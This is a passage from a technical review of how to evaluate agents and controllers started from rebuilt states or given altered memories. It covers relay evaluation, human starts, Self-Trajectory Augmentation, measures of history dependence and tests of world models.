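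Researchers disagree somewhat about how to score technical failures. In 49 of 5,748 usable runs in *SecondChance*, either the software serving the model rejected the restored history or the model returned no message. Twelve of these cases involved one small model whose message format did not accept several tool calls at once. Dokme and colleagues report such runs separately but also count them as failures to recover. The Accio Team does not score technical failures. Excluding them is better for a rebuilt-state test, because a fault in the test software is not evidence of whether the controller needs its history.

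### Clearing or setting the controller's memory

Restoring the environment does not clear the controller's memory. When the system in *Planarian* returns to a saved state, the agent keeps its context, including the record of its failed attempts. That helps an agent search for a solution, but it would invalidate a rebuilt-state test. For that test, the evaluator has to start a language-model agent in a new context or reset a recurrent network's hidden values.

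History is harder to remove when a network receives several frames at once. If the evaluator fills every slot with the current frame, the input looks as if nothing is moving. If the evaluator uses blank frames instead, the network may have seen them only at the start of a run, or never.

To measure the effect of clearing the memory, the evaluator also needs a condition in which the controller keeps it. This is easy if the evaluator saved the hidden values and the network has not changed. Replaying all the earlier inputs also works. Otherwise, the evaluator may be unable to reconstruct the memory.

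Qureshi (2026), in *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration*, asks whether the hidden values of a new version of a network can be calculated from those of an old version that received the same inputs. An evaluator could face this problem when comparing two versions of a controller at the same point in a recorded run. Qureshi's proofs cover linear recurrent models, in which each new hidden value is a weighted sum of the previous hidden values and the input.

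A model with a single hidden value $h$ is enough to show the difficulty. Let $h_0=0$ and

$$h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input. After two inputs, $h_2=\lambda x_1+x_2$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 0) both give $h_2=2$. A new version with $\lambda=0.8$ would hold 2.6 after (2, 1) and 3.2 after (4, 0). The old value, 2, does not contain enough information to choose between them. If the old system had also kept $x_1$, the ambiguity would disappear.

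Qureshi works out how much extra information the old system must keep when nobody knows the new weights in advance. The model has $d$ hidden values and one input per step, and the inputs can steer all $d$ values. If the weights change by a small amount $\varepsilon$, an approximation of order $k$ has an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{k+1}$. In the worst case, this takes $kd$ extra numbers, and no continuous summary can use fewer. Exact recovery can take many more, even with one hidden value. After $t$ steps it can require $t-1$ extra numbers, which together with the current value is as many as in the whole input history.

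Practical accuracy may need far fewer extra numbers than the formula gives. In one example with four hidden values and $k=2$, the formula gives eight, but one was enough for a typical error of 0.0001 after 12 steps, for weight changes within a fixed range.

Replaying only the recent inputs can also work if the model forgets quickly. Suppose that each step multiplies the influence of the old memory by at most $\kappa<1$, and that a new input adds at most $B$. The memory can then never exceed $B/(1-\kappa)$. If the evaluator starts from zero and replays the last $L$ inputs, the error is at most

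$$\frac{B}{1-\kappa}\,\kappa^L.$$

With $B=1$, getting the error below 0.01 takes 8 inputs for $\kappa=0.5$, 66 for $\kappa=0.9$ and 917 for $\kappa=0.99$. Replaying recent inputs is not much help with a controller that has to remember something for a whole run. In the T-Maze, for example, the last few steps along the top row no longer show the starting signal, so replaying them would not restore a recurrent agent's record of which colour it saw.

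### Other reasons for a failure

If a controller fails when started from an accurate copy of a state with an empty memory, that does not prove it was relying on its history. The state may be unfamiliar to it. To check this, the evaluator can rebuild states that the controller reached itself. If the controller succeeds in those states but fails in states that another controller reached, the loss of its history cannot fully explain the failures. However, an empty memory halfway through a task may also be unfamiliar, even in states the controller reached itself. As a further check, the evaluator can give the controller the memory from a different run that reached the same state.

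The state may also be impossible to solve. A reference solver, such as a program or a recorded sequence of successful actions, can show that a solution exists. It should have the same available actions and move limit as the controller. If it can also see information hidden from the controller, its success shows only that the task is possible in principle, and the controller may have had no way to find the solution.

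Dokme and colleagues tried to settle this before testing any agents. Of their 129 saved errors, they demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that no available action could fix another 15, and could not decide about the remaining 57. Agents fixed none of the 15 "impossible" errors and only four of the undecided ones. Without these labels, all the failures would have looked alike. Even a demonstrated fix does not guarantee that the agent can still finish the whole task.

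Fingerprints may reveal errors in the rebuilt state. The evaluator can also check for errors by restoring the controller's saved memory along with the environment. The controller should then do about as well as in the uninterrupted run. If it does worse, the rebuilt environment is the likely cause.

Finally, the controller may need its memory because the current observation leaves out part of the state. To control for this, the experimenter supplies a sufficient summary, which contains the missing facts about the present but not the path that led there. The summary is the robot's velocity in the docking task and the colour of the starting signal in the T-Maze. It should not recommend an action, because the test would then measure whether the controller can follow instructions.

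An evaluator can give such a summary to a language-model agent as a sentence, but may have to give an image-based network the same information in a form it can process, such as a second frame in Pong. If the summary restores the controller's performance, the controller was missing information it needed. If only the full history restores it, the controller may rely on some other feature of the path, or it may be unable to use the summary.

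### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests one controller in three conditions, with 100 states in each. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Memory at the start | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Own states with history | saved memory restored | 95 |
| Own states rebuilt | empty | 90 |
| States reached by another controller, rebuilt | empty | 45 |

The top two rows use the same 100 states and the same method of restoring the environment, so apart from chance, the five-point difference comes from clearing the memory. That difference includes the effects of losing useful information and any confusion caused by an empty memory. If a summary of the missing facts brought the score back to 95, lost information would be the more likely cause. The evaluator should also compare the score of 95 with the score in uninterrupted runs, because a faulty copy of the environment could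 lower the scores in both rows.

The bottom two rows both start with an empty memory, so the 45-point difference comes from the choice of states. The other controller's states could be less familiar, harder or impossible to solve. Suppose a reference solver succeeds in all 100 of the controller's own states but in only 80 of the other controller's 100. If the controller did as well in those 80 as in its own, it would succeed in 90% of them, or 72. It actually succeeds in 45. On this estimate, 18 points of the loss come from states the solver could not solve, and the other 27 from states it could.

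History may account for more than five points of the total 50-point loss, because memory might matter more in the other controller's states, and none of the three conditions tests this. The evaluator could test it by replaying the other controller's observations into this controller's memory, then letting this controller continue from the same states. That history might also be unfamiliar to this controller, but the result would show whether any memory of the path helps.

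The five-point gap is also uncertain. If the top two rows came from separate sets of 100 states, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{100}+\frac{0.90\times0.10}{100}}\approx0.037.$$

A 95% confidence interval would then run from about −2 to 12 points, and from about 34 to 56 points for the larger gap. If each condition used a separate set of states, the evaluator would need roughly 430 states per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point loss.

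Using the same states in both conditions can help because the evaluator can count how many results changed. In the clearest case, five states change from success to failure and none change the other way. If both directions were equally likely, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16 (about 6%). In the least clear case, ten states change from success to failure and five from failure to success, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time. Even the clearest case does not meet the usual 5% threshold, so this test cannot rule out that clearing the memory made no difference.

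The uncertainty grows if several states come from the same run. Suppose the 100 states come from 20 runs, five from each, and results within a run have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 states then carry about as much information as 33 independent states, and the interval for separate sets widens to about −8 to 18 points. Dokme and colleagues allow for this dependence by resampling whole tasks instead of individual runs. In one part of their study, each model's 54 runs per condition came from only 14 tasks.

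## Starting a controller where another one left off

In the worked example, most of the loss came from states that another controller had reached. Researchers have run real tests of this kind since at least 2015, using states reached by people as well as by programs. Many controllers do badly from such states, including some that have no memory and so cannot be affected by missing history.

### Human starts

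Atari agents play through an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. The emulator is deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same game, and an agent can score well by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. The usual precaution was to make the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start, up to 30, but this changes the opening only slightly.

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) added a harder test called human starts. For each game, the researchers picked 100 random moments from a professional player's games. The agent took over at each one and played until the game ended or the total playing time, including the human's part, reached 30 minutes. Only points scored by the agent counted.

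*Observe and Look Further* (2018) lists the median score of Rainbow, a later and stronger relative of DQN, over 57 games as 231% with ordinary starts and 153% with human starts. On this scale, 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The mean fell proportionally less, from 874% to 776%.

Unfamiliar positions may not explain all of this drop, because the two tests can differ in other ways. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), for example, the human-starts test stopped after 30 minutes of game time, while the ordinary test ran for 139. The human starting positions may also be harder or leave fewer points to win. A human-starts test can show that an agent's score depends on where it begins, but it can't identify the cause.

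Human starts also don't test an agent on new positions if it has already trained on them. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) used saved human positions in training, so it tested its agents from 100 different ones.

### On the path, off it and out of reach

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a clearer account of what "unfamiliar" could mean. They divide the possible states $S$ by how an agent with policy $\pi$ could reach them. On-path states, $S_{\text{on}}$, are those that $\pi$ visits with more than some small probability from the permitted starts. Reachable states are those that at least one policy visits with more than that probability. The other two groups follow from these:

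$$S_{\text{off}}=S_{\text{reachable}}\setminus S_{\text{on}},\qquad S_{\text{unreachable}}=S\setminus S_{\text{reachable}}.$$

Witty and colleagues use "on-policy" and "off-policy" for on-path and off-path. In the Frozen T-Maze, being in the top row after a purple signal is off the settled agent's path, but another agent could easily get there. An unreachable state obeys the rules of the game, but no sequence of moves leads to it from the permitted starts, so an evaluator can create it only by setting the state directly.

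Success in an off-path state can be misleading, because the agent may have visited that state early in training, before it settled on its current route. Testing the agent in an unreachable state rules out this explanation, since it can't have seen that exact state before.

Witty and colleagues tested agents on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along each line segment of a grid for the first time while avoiding five enemies. The agents were relatives of DQN that saw only the current frame and the three before it, so they used very little history. To get off-path states, the researchers took them from human games, made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or started it midway through another trained agent's game, a method they called "agent swaps".

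To create unreachable states, they wrote their own version of the game in which they could change one thing at a time. In one case, marking a single line segment as already travelled put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level but cut its reward by about a factor of ten. After changes like this, or when the player started in a random place, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. It also overestimated the points it would get from both off-path and unreachable states.

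Changing one feature of the state at a time shows which one causes trouble, whereas a position from someone else's game differs in many ways at once. To check whether the changed games were simply harder, Witty and colleagues also trained new agents on each change. Agents trained with some segments already filled earned 77% of the ordinary score, and those trained with random starting places earned 90%, so the original agent's failures on these changes were due mostly to the agent rather than to a harder game. But when the researchers removed some of the enemies, even an agent trained on that version earned only 14%, so a low score there is much weaker evidence of a fault in the original agent.

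Beginning each training game with 50 random actions made training more varied, and agents trained this way earned almost twice as much from human starts and in all the changed games. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation that fits policy confounding: an agent that learns from more of the reachable states is less likely to rely on a correlation that holds only during training.

### Relay evaluation

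Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, carried out a much larger version of the agent-swap test, which they call relay evaluation. One of their motivating cases is a self-driving system that has to take over from a human in the middle of a journey. (A coding agent that inherits half-finished work faces a similar problem.)

The experiments used four simulated robots: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. Each of four training methods produced ten agents per robot, 160 in all. Three of the methods were the standard algorithms PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. The fourth was a version of PPO designed to withstand small disturbances to the agent's observations (SA-PPO for the humanoid and ATLA-PPO for the others).

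Each agent took turns as the test agent and as a "stranger", the agent that supplies the states. Each stranger made 200 runs of up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers kept the 100 with the highest total reward. They drew five random states from each of these runs, for 500 states per stranger. The test agent then took over from each state and passed if it went another 500 steps without the simulator ending the run. The simulator normally ends a run when the robot falls over.

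This procedure avoids starting an agent from a state where the robot is already falling. Lan and colleagues call a state controllable if it lies on a high-reward run with at least $L$ steps left, meaning $t\le T-L$ for a state at step $t$ of a run of length $T$. They use $L=500$. The stranger's own run is evidence that at least one agent can continue from the state.

The table gives the percentage of states from which the test agents failed. The main figure in each cell is for strangers trained with the same method as the test agent, and the brackets give the range across strangers from all four methods. The second column gives the range of failure rates when the strangers started from their own states.

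| Robot | Strangers, own states | SAC | TD3 | PPO | SA-PPO or ATLA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.1–3.9 | 38.0 (33.6–83.8) | 60.5 (60.5–96.2) | 81.6 (78.4–92.9) | 77.0 (63.2–77.0) |
| Walker | 0–0.8 | 26.9 (14.5–26.9) | 36.9 (25.0–36.9) | 70.1 (70.1–87.0) | 76.2 (75.1–88.9) |
| Hopper | 0–0.9 | 32.6 (23.8–32.6) | 19.8 (19.8–44.1) | 56.5 (56.5–70.2) | 39.5 (36.8–43.8) |
| Ant | 0.6–1.3 | 2.7 (2.3–2.9) | 10.0 (7.6–10.0) | 3.5 (3.1–4.0) | 3.8 (3.5–4.3) |

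The best-known result is for PPO on the humanoid, with failure rates of 3.9% and 81.6%, each averaged over ten agents. Lan and colleagues describe the 3.9% as the rate in regular testing, but in their results table it is how often the PPO strangers failed from their own selected states. That is a better baseline here because both rates use the same states, restored in the same way, so neither a faulty copy nor an impossible position can explain most of the gap.

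The results vary a lot around the averages. For SAC agents on the humanoid, the average is 38.0%, with a reported spread of 33.9 points. The ant is easy for all the agents, probably because a robot with four legs rarely falls over.

Lan and colleagues also checked whether the simulator registered falls too readily. They let SAC-controlled humanoids continue after a registered fall and counted a failure only if the agent earned less than 500 points in the next 500 steps, where about 2,800 is normal. The failure rate on other SAC agents' states was still 31%.

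### Failing without a history to miss

None of this requires memory. In the paper's notation, every policy is a function of the current state alone, $\pi(s)$. The SAC and TD3 agents use plain networks with two layers of 256 units, which carry nothing from one step to the next. The paper uses the same notation for PPO but refers to other groups' software instead of describing the networks.

Such an agent responds to a given state in the same way whether it or another controller reached that state. A takeover removes nothing from its input, so reading the history cannot have caused the failure. The agent must be responding badly to the state itself, like controller C in the corridor.

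The failures seem to happen because the agents have different running styles. Each SAC agent tends to hold the humanoid's upper body in one fixed posture, but the posture varies between agents. An agent that takes over has to bring the body into its own posture without losing balance. Most of the failures come soon after the takeover. When agents started from other SAC agents' states, 31% of attempts failed within 100 steps and 38% within 500.

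When Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six humanoid agents visited, the states hardly overlapped between agents, even those trained with the same algorithm. An SAC agent's estimate of future reward was lower in states from which it went on to fail. Those lower estimates could still have been too high, so this result is consistent with the overestimates that Witty and colleagues found.

Some of these states may also be harder for almost any agent except the one that produced them. SA-PPO agents earned the highest rewards on the humanoid, and their states caused the most failures for every kind of test agent. When Lan and colleagues used strangers trained with random settings, the failure rate of ordinary SAC agents dropped from 38.0% to 16.6%. They suggest that some of those strangers ran more slowly and so were easier to take over from. A stranger's low failure rate shows that a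 state is controllable, but an agent with a different running style may still find it hard.

For a test agent with memory, evaluators would also need the extra conditions from the worked example.

### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

One possible remedy is to let an agent practise from other agents' states, which Lan and colleagues tried with SAC. With states from only one other agent, the humanoid's failure rate from unfamiliar SAC agents' states rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that one agent's runs. With states from 16 agents, the rate fell to 13.2%, but the researchers had to train those 16 agents first.

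Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA) uses the agent's own past instead. An agent's running style changes during training, so its old states can be unfamiliar to its current policy. The method works as follows:

1. During training, the system stores states that the agent passes through if the next 50 rewards are good enough, by default among the top 75% of recent states.
2. About 90% of the time, a new training run starts from a stored state and lasts up to 100 steps. Otherwise it starts in the usual way.
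3. To choose the stored state, the system draws five candidates with sufficiently high scores and picks the one where the agent currently expects the least future reward, which is probably the one it would handle worst.

This uses the same three million steps of experience as ordinary SAC. The table gives failure rates (in %) on the humanoid.

| States from | Ordinary SAC | SAC that keeps all its old data | SAC with 16 other agents' states | SAC with STA |
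|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 38.0 | 34.1 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| TD3 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 48.8 | 43.4 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| SA-PPO | 83.8 | 80.1 | 58.1 | 25.2 |

Across the humanoid, walker and hopper, STA cut the failure rate to a third or less in 10 of 12 comparisons. Ordinary performance did not suffer, and on the humanoid the average reward rose slightly, from 5,650 to 5,899. But for the walker and hopper, states from 16 other agents worked even better than STA.

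The third column shows a control that kept all the old data in the replay buffer. This barely helped on the humanoid and made the walker worse, so the benefit of STA comes from acting again in old states, not just from learning from old records of them. In the T-Maze, by contrast, a large buffer was enough to protect DQN.

STA agents still run in a single posture, and they appear to have become better at recovering it rather than learning to run in every style. Their stored states did not fully cover the regions that the strangers visited, which suggests that the agents were not simply memorising more positions. The reported gains may be slightly too high, because Lan and colleagues compared several settings on the same strangers and reported the ones that did well.

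### Restarts near the end of a game

Training from saved states can also make a controller look better than it is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, trained a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to play Pac-Man from a text version of the maze. The model moved one step at a time and had to collect every ordinary pellet, with three extra lives. In the last stage of training, the maze had four ghosts and 118 pellets. Many training games restarted from states saved 4 to 32 steps before a death, to give the model practice at difficult moments.

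In one training batch, the model cleared all 192 of its games. When it started from the beginning on eight mazes held out from training, it cleared 78 of 96, or 81%. Wang and colleagues looked into the perfect batch and found that 132 of the 192 games were restarts in the final stage. These restarts used just eleven saved states, twelve times each:

| Pellets left at the restart | Saved states | Games |
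|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48 |
| 10–15 | 4 | 48 |
| 58–60 | 3 | 36 |

In 48 of these games, then, the model only had to collect a single pellet. A late state is usually an easier task because there is less left to do and fewer chances to make a fatal mistake. As a rough illustration, suppose that every pellet carries the same risk of losing the game. If the model clears 118 pellets 81.25% of the time, its chance of clearing the last $k$ is

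$$0.8125^{k/118}.$$

That is 90% for 59 pellets, 97% for 15 and 99.8% for one. A model with the same skill would therefore clear about 127 of the 132 restarts, or 96%. On this assumption, the shorter task alone explains most of the gap between the two scores.

The assumption is crude, since the risk also depends on the ghosts and on how many lives are left. States saved just before a death should be more dangerous than average, which would make the restarts harder. But all eleven states came from two training mazes and three earlier games, so familiarity may have made the restarts easier. The two scores also come from different training runs. In the run that produced the 78 clears, the corresponding training batch had 180 clears out of 192. Wang and colleagues did not run a controlled test of how success changes with the number of pellets left, so their data cannot separate these effects.

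### Matching the remaining difficulty

The most direct solution is to compare restarts at 15 pellets with ordinary games that got down to 15 pellets. An evaluator can record when each ordinary game reaches that point and count how many of those games the controller goes on to clear. If 80 of the 96 ordinary games had reached it (80 is an invented number), the 78 clears would give a success rate of 97.5% to compare with the restarts. The restarted games should also have similar mazes, lives and ghost positions, and the same number of moves left.

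Other tasks have no simple count of what remains, but an evaluator can estimate how hard a state is by giving it to several controllers. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to build sets of test states that work for many controllers instead of targeting the weaknesses of one. Each test case is a state plus a key that fixes all later random events, so every controller faces the same conditions.

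A group of trained policies attempts each candidate case. The difficulty score is the share of policies that fail, provided at least one succeeds, so seven failures out of ten give a score of 0.7. If all ten fail, the score is zero and the case is left out, because nobody has shown that it can be solved. The cases are then grouped by the behaviour they produce, and only the hardest in each group are kept, so that the set stays varied.

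The requirement that at least one policy succeeds has the same purpose as the controllable states in relay evaluation. It does not guarantee fairness, since a policy may succeed by luck under one set of random events. An evaluator who wants to know what a controller can do reliably should repeat the test with several random keys.

For a comparison between two sets of states, the scores are more useful than the final selection of hard cases. The evaluator can sort the states into difficulty bands and compare results within each band, as in this invented example:

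| | Easier states | Harder states | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's own states | 76 of 80 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 88 of 100 |
| Another controller's states | 36 of 40 (90%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 69 of 100 |

The overall gap is 19 points, but within each band it is five. Most of the overall gap exists because the other controller's set contains more of the harder states.

This method has a serious weakness if the states are also unfamiliar to the policies that produce the scores. A group of PPO agents, for example, would rate many humanoid states produced by other PPO agents as very hard, although the agents that produced those states rarely failed from them. Matching on such a score could remove the effect that relay evaluation is meant to measure. A planning program, or new agents trained from the states in question as in the Amidar experiments, would give a measure of difficulty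 that depends less on which states the tested controller has seen.

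## Keeping the state fixed and changing the history

Matching two sets of states for difficulty is hard. An evaluator can avoid having to match them by starting the controller twice from the same state, changing only its history or memory, and comparing what it does each time.

### Measuring the change in action

Suppose that histories $h$ and $h'$ both lead to state $s$, and let $\pi(a\mid s,h)$ be the probability that the controller chooses action $a$ in that state after history $h$. A common way to compare the two sets of probabilities is the total variation distance:

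$$D(s,h,h')=\tfrac12\sum_a\left|\pi(a\mid s,h)-\pi(a\mid s,h')\right|.$$

The distance $D$ is 0 if the history makes no difference and 1 if the controller never chooses the same action after both histories. In the earlier "lane zero" example, the distance between the two opening moves is 0.5. The average of $D$ over many states, and over pairs of histories leading to each state, measures the controller's history dependence.

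This average can hide rare but large changes, so it helps to report the largest distances as well. A controller that switches to a completely different action in 2% of states, and ignores its history in the rest, scores only 0.02.

Sampling can also make the estimated distance positive when the true distance is zero. Suppose a controller picks between two actions with equal probability whatever its history, and the evaluator records 20 choices after each of two histories. The estimated distance will be about 0.13 on average. To correct for this, the evaluator can collect two batches of choices after the same history and measure the distance between them.

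An evaluator needs to measure both whether changing the history changes the controller's actions and whether it changes its success, because different actions may be equally good and the same action may be followed by different results. For example, the move-counting controller B makes the same move from cell 3 of the corridor with or without its history, but passes only with it. Its actions differ one move later, in cell 4, where it moves up if its count is four and right if its count is one. The evaluator therefore has to compare actions in states all along the remaining route.

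### Histories that support the same beliefs

In a partly observed task, even a perfect controller can act differently in the same state if its past observations differ. In one example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent may listen as often as it likes before opening one, and each time it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. It should be 85% sure that the tiger is on the left after hearing "left" once, and 97% sure after hearing it twice. The tiger is in the same place both times, but it may make sense to listen again in the first case and open the right-hand door in the second.

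It is fairer to require the controller to act the same after histories that support the same beliefs. Hearing "left, right, left" leaves the agent 85% sure of the left, just as a single "left" does, because the "right" cancels one "left". With no deadline, the agent has no reason to act differently in the two cases.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, state this requirement formally. Let $b(h)$ be the probability of each possible hidden state given the history $h$. A policy is belief-measurable if some rule $\tilde\pi$ satisfies

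$$\pi(\cdot\mid h)=\tilde\pi(b(h))\quad\text{for every history } h.$$

In classical planning theory, at least one optimal policy always has this property. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that language-model agents generally lack it, because two histories that support the same belief are different texts, and the model responds to the text. Their remedy is to compute the belief in a separate program and show the model only the result.

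The argument gives a reason to expect this dependence but not its size, so an evaluator still has to measure it. Calculating $b(h)$ exactly requires a full model of the task, which is rarely available outside small problems. Without one, the evaluator can use pairs of histories that must support the same belief, such as the same independent readings in a different order.

### When less dependence is worse

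Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, defines a measure for a related case. He says that a policy has "behavioural dependency" if its action probabilities change with its memory while the current observation stays fixed. To measure this, he puts the policy through two different earlier experiences, or probes, $p_0$ and $p_1$, and then gives it the same observation $o^*$. If $R_\pi(p,o^*)$ is the policy's average action probabilities after probe $p$, the measure is

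$$d(\pi)=\lVert R_\pi(p_0,o^*)-R_\pi(p_1,o^*)\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences. It runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the total variation distance. Galozy averages the probabilities before comparing them, so opposite changes can cancel. If each probe leaves memories that lead to "left" half the time and "right" the other half, $d$ is zero although the memory decides every action.

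Fixing the observation still allows the state to differ. In Galozy's tasks, the probe reveals one of two hidden modes, and each mode has a different correct action at $o^*$. A good policy must therefore depend on its memory. If the wrong action costs at least $\Delta$ and the best possible return is $V_{\max}$, he proves that any policy with $d(\pi)\le\varepsilon$ has a worst-case return of at most

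$$V_{\max}-\frac{\Delta}{2}(1-\varepsilon).$$

The proof starts with the case $d=0$, where the policy has the same action probabilities in both modes. The probabilities of the two correct actions then add up to at most one, so in at least one mode the policy is right no more than half the time. Because probabilities sum to one, no single action can account for more than half of $d$, so we can tighten the bound by replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/2$. At $d=1$, for example, the original lower bound on the loss is zero, but the tighter one is $\Delta/4$.

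Galozy also trained recurrent networks that were shown the mode at the start, then a series of distractions, and had to choose the matching action at $o^*$. He first trained them with both modes equally common until $d$ exceeded 1.90. When he continued training with one mode appearing 98% of the time, $d$ fell to an average of 1.37 over ten runs. The networks' return stayed close to the best possible in the common mode but fell in the rare one. The second stage also used a smaller reward for the final choice, but this did not cause the drop in $d$, which stayed at 1.94 when the common mode appeared only 60% of the time.

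The same pattern appears in the T-Maze, where PPO loses the starting signal. In either case, an evaluator might mistake the drop in history dependence for progress.

### Clearing a controller's memory

The simplest way to change a history is to erase it, as Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did with a simulated walking robot in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*. The robot's controller is a recurrent network of 3,609 values whose labels come from a map of the fruit fly's nervous system. The robot had to stay up for 12 seconds and cover at least 70% of the commanded distance, on seven kinds of ground and at three speeds. With its memory intact, it succeeded in 19 of the 21 conditions. When the researchers set the network's motor memory to zero before every decision, 50 times a second, the robot failed in all 21, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds.

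They also tested single decisions. At 252 recorded states, they changed only one part of the network's input or memory and compared the next action with the original one. This is close to the measure $D$, except that the second history is an empty memory and the result is the largest change in a motor command instead of a difference in probabilities. Clearing the memory changed the commands by a median of 2.4 units (excluding the first moment of each run, when the memory was already empty). Deleting all information about the body and the requested speed changed them by only 1.5. Replacing the depth image had no effect because that part of the network was inactive.

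Both results show that this controller depends on its memory, but not that it needs any facts about the past. The network updates each value by

$$h_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)h_t+\alpha r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is a target computed from the current input and the previous memory, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.15 and 0.71 depending on the value. With a steady target, $h$ approaches $r$ over several steps. If $h$ starts from zero every time, it only ever reaches $\alpha r$. Constant resetting therefore probably weakens the motor signals even when the past contains nothing useful. It also removes the influence that the values have on each other from one step to the next, as Guan and colleagues point out.

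A single reset would be a milder test, because the controller could rebuild its memory from later inputs. Copying in the memory from another run that had reached nearly the same posture would be better still, because the signals would keep their normal strength. The study, a preprint about one trained network, included neither condition.

### Swapping in another memory

*RecastVLA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into a short series of movements. Its memory is the weights of a small network, which the system adjusts slightly after each decision. The researchers ran one trained policy on 50 simulated manipulation tasks and compared an empty memory with memories from other tasks, using the same starting scenes and random seeds in each condition.

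| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard starting memory, then normal updates | 72.4% |
| Standard starting memory restored before every decision | 67.7% |
| Memory from a similar task, then normal updates | 74.6% |
| Memory from an unrelated task, then normal updates | 60.4% |

Restoring the starting memory before every decision lowers the success rate by about five points, so the information the policy gathers during a task is useful. A separately trained version with no memory system succeeded 61.7% of the time, well below the policy with constant resets. Most of the gap between the full system and the version without memory must therefore come from something other than the history of the current task. Comparing only those two systems would have more than doubled the apparent value of that history.

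The scene and instruction are the same as in the first row of the table. Only the starting memory differs, and the imported memories contain no facts about the new scene. Memory from an unrelated task lowers success by 12 points, and the policy often fails to recover even though it keeps updating. When it does succeed, it uses about 48% of the allowed time instead of about 30%. The history harms performance here, although the policy never trained with imported memories, so their unfamiliarity may be part of the reason. The small gain from a similar task shows that memory can also help by preparing the policy for a type of movement.

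Needed and harmful memory can look identical if the evaluator only clears it. Compare an agent in the T-Maze that remembers the colour of the starting signal with the move-counting controller B at cell 3 of the five-cell corridor:

| Memory at the start | T-Maze agent, after a green signal | Controller B, two moves allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | passes | passes |
| Empty | passes half the time at best | fails |
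| From a run in a different state | goes to the wrong goal after a purple signal | fails with a count of one |
| From a different route to the same state | passes | fails with a count of five |

You could not tell from the first three rows which controller has a fault. In the last row, the T-Maze agent took a roundabout path but saw the same green signal, so its memory, which tracks the state, still holds the right fact. B reached cell 3 after stepping back once, which left its count at five, and it turns up into the wall because its memory tracks the route instead of the state.

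Failure after loading a memory from a different state does not by itself show that a controller is defective. A controller that relies on a remembered fact will make mistakes when someone changes that fact, and it may do worse than with no memory at all. (Evaluators can run a similar test on a language-model agent by placing errors in its context.) The unrelated memories in *RecastVLA* are a different case because the current instruction alone should have made the old task irrelevant.

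### Sequences that reach the same state

Some models never receive the state and have to work it out from a sequence of actions. Evaluators can test such a model by giving it two sequences that end in the same state, without inspecting its memory. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops two such tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules.

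They started from a weakness in an earlier test, which checked whether a model's next move was legal. One example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two different positions may allow the same moves for a long time, so a test has to compare longer continuations. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory, guarantees that for any two truly different states, some continuation is legal from one but not from the other.

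The sequence compression test uses two sequences that reach the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model allows exactly the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. The sequence distinction test uses two sequences that reach different states, so some continuations should be allowed after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's own differences that are real. A model that allowed the same continuations after every sequence would pass the first test and fail the second. In the main experiments, a continuation counted as allowed if the model gave each step a probability above 1%.

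Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The state was the current junction and the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random wandering.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
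|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But when two routes led to the same junction and had the same destination, it allowed different continuations in 90% of cases. Its low distinction recall is weaker evidence of a fault, because a network that has only seen shortest routes can be expected to reject legal turns that waste time.

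To see whether these errors mattered, Vafa and colleagues forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With detours on 10% of steps, the shortest-route network produced a valid route only 6% of the time. The network trained on random routes almost always produced one, even though it had failed the compression test for half of the states. Failing that test can therefore have little practical effect. A pair fails if a step has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other, so they also tried other thresholds.

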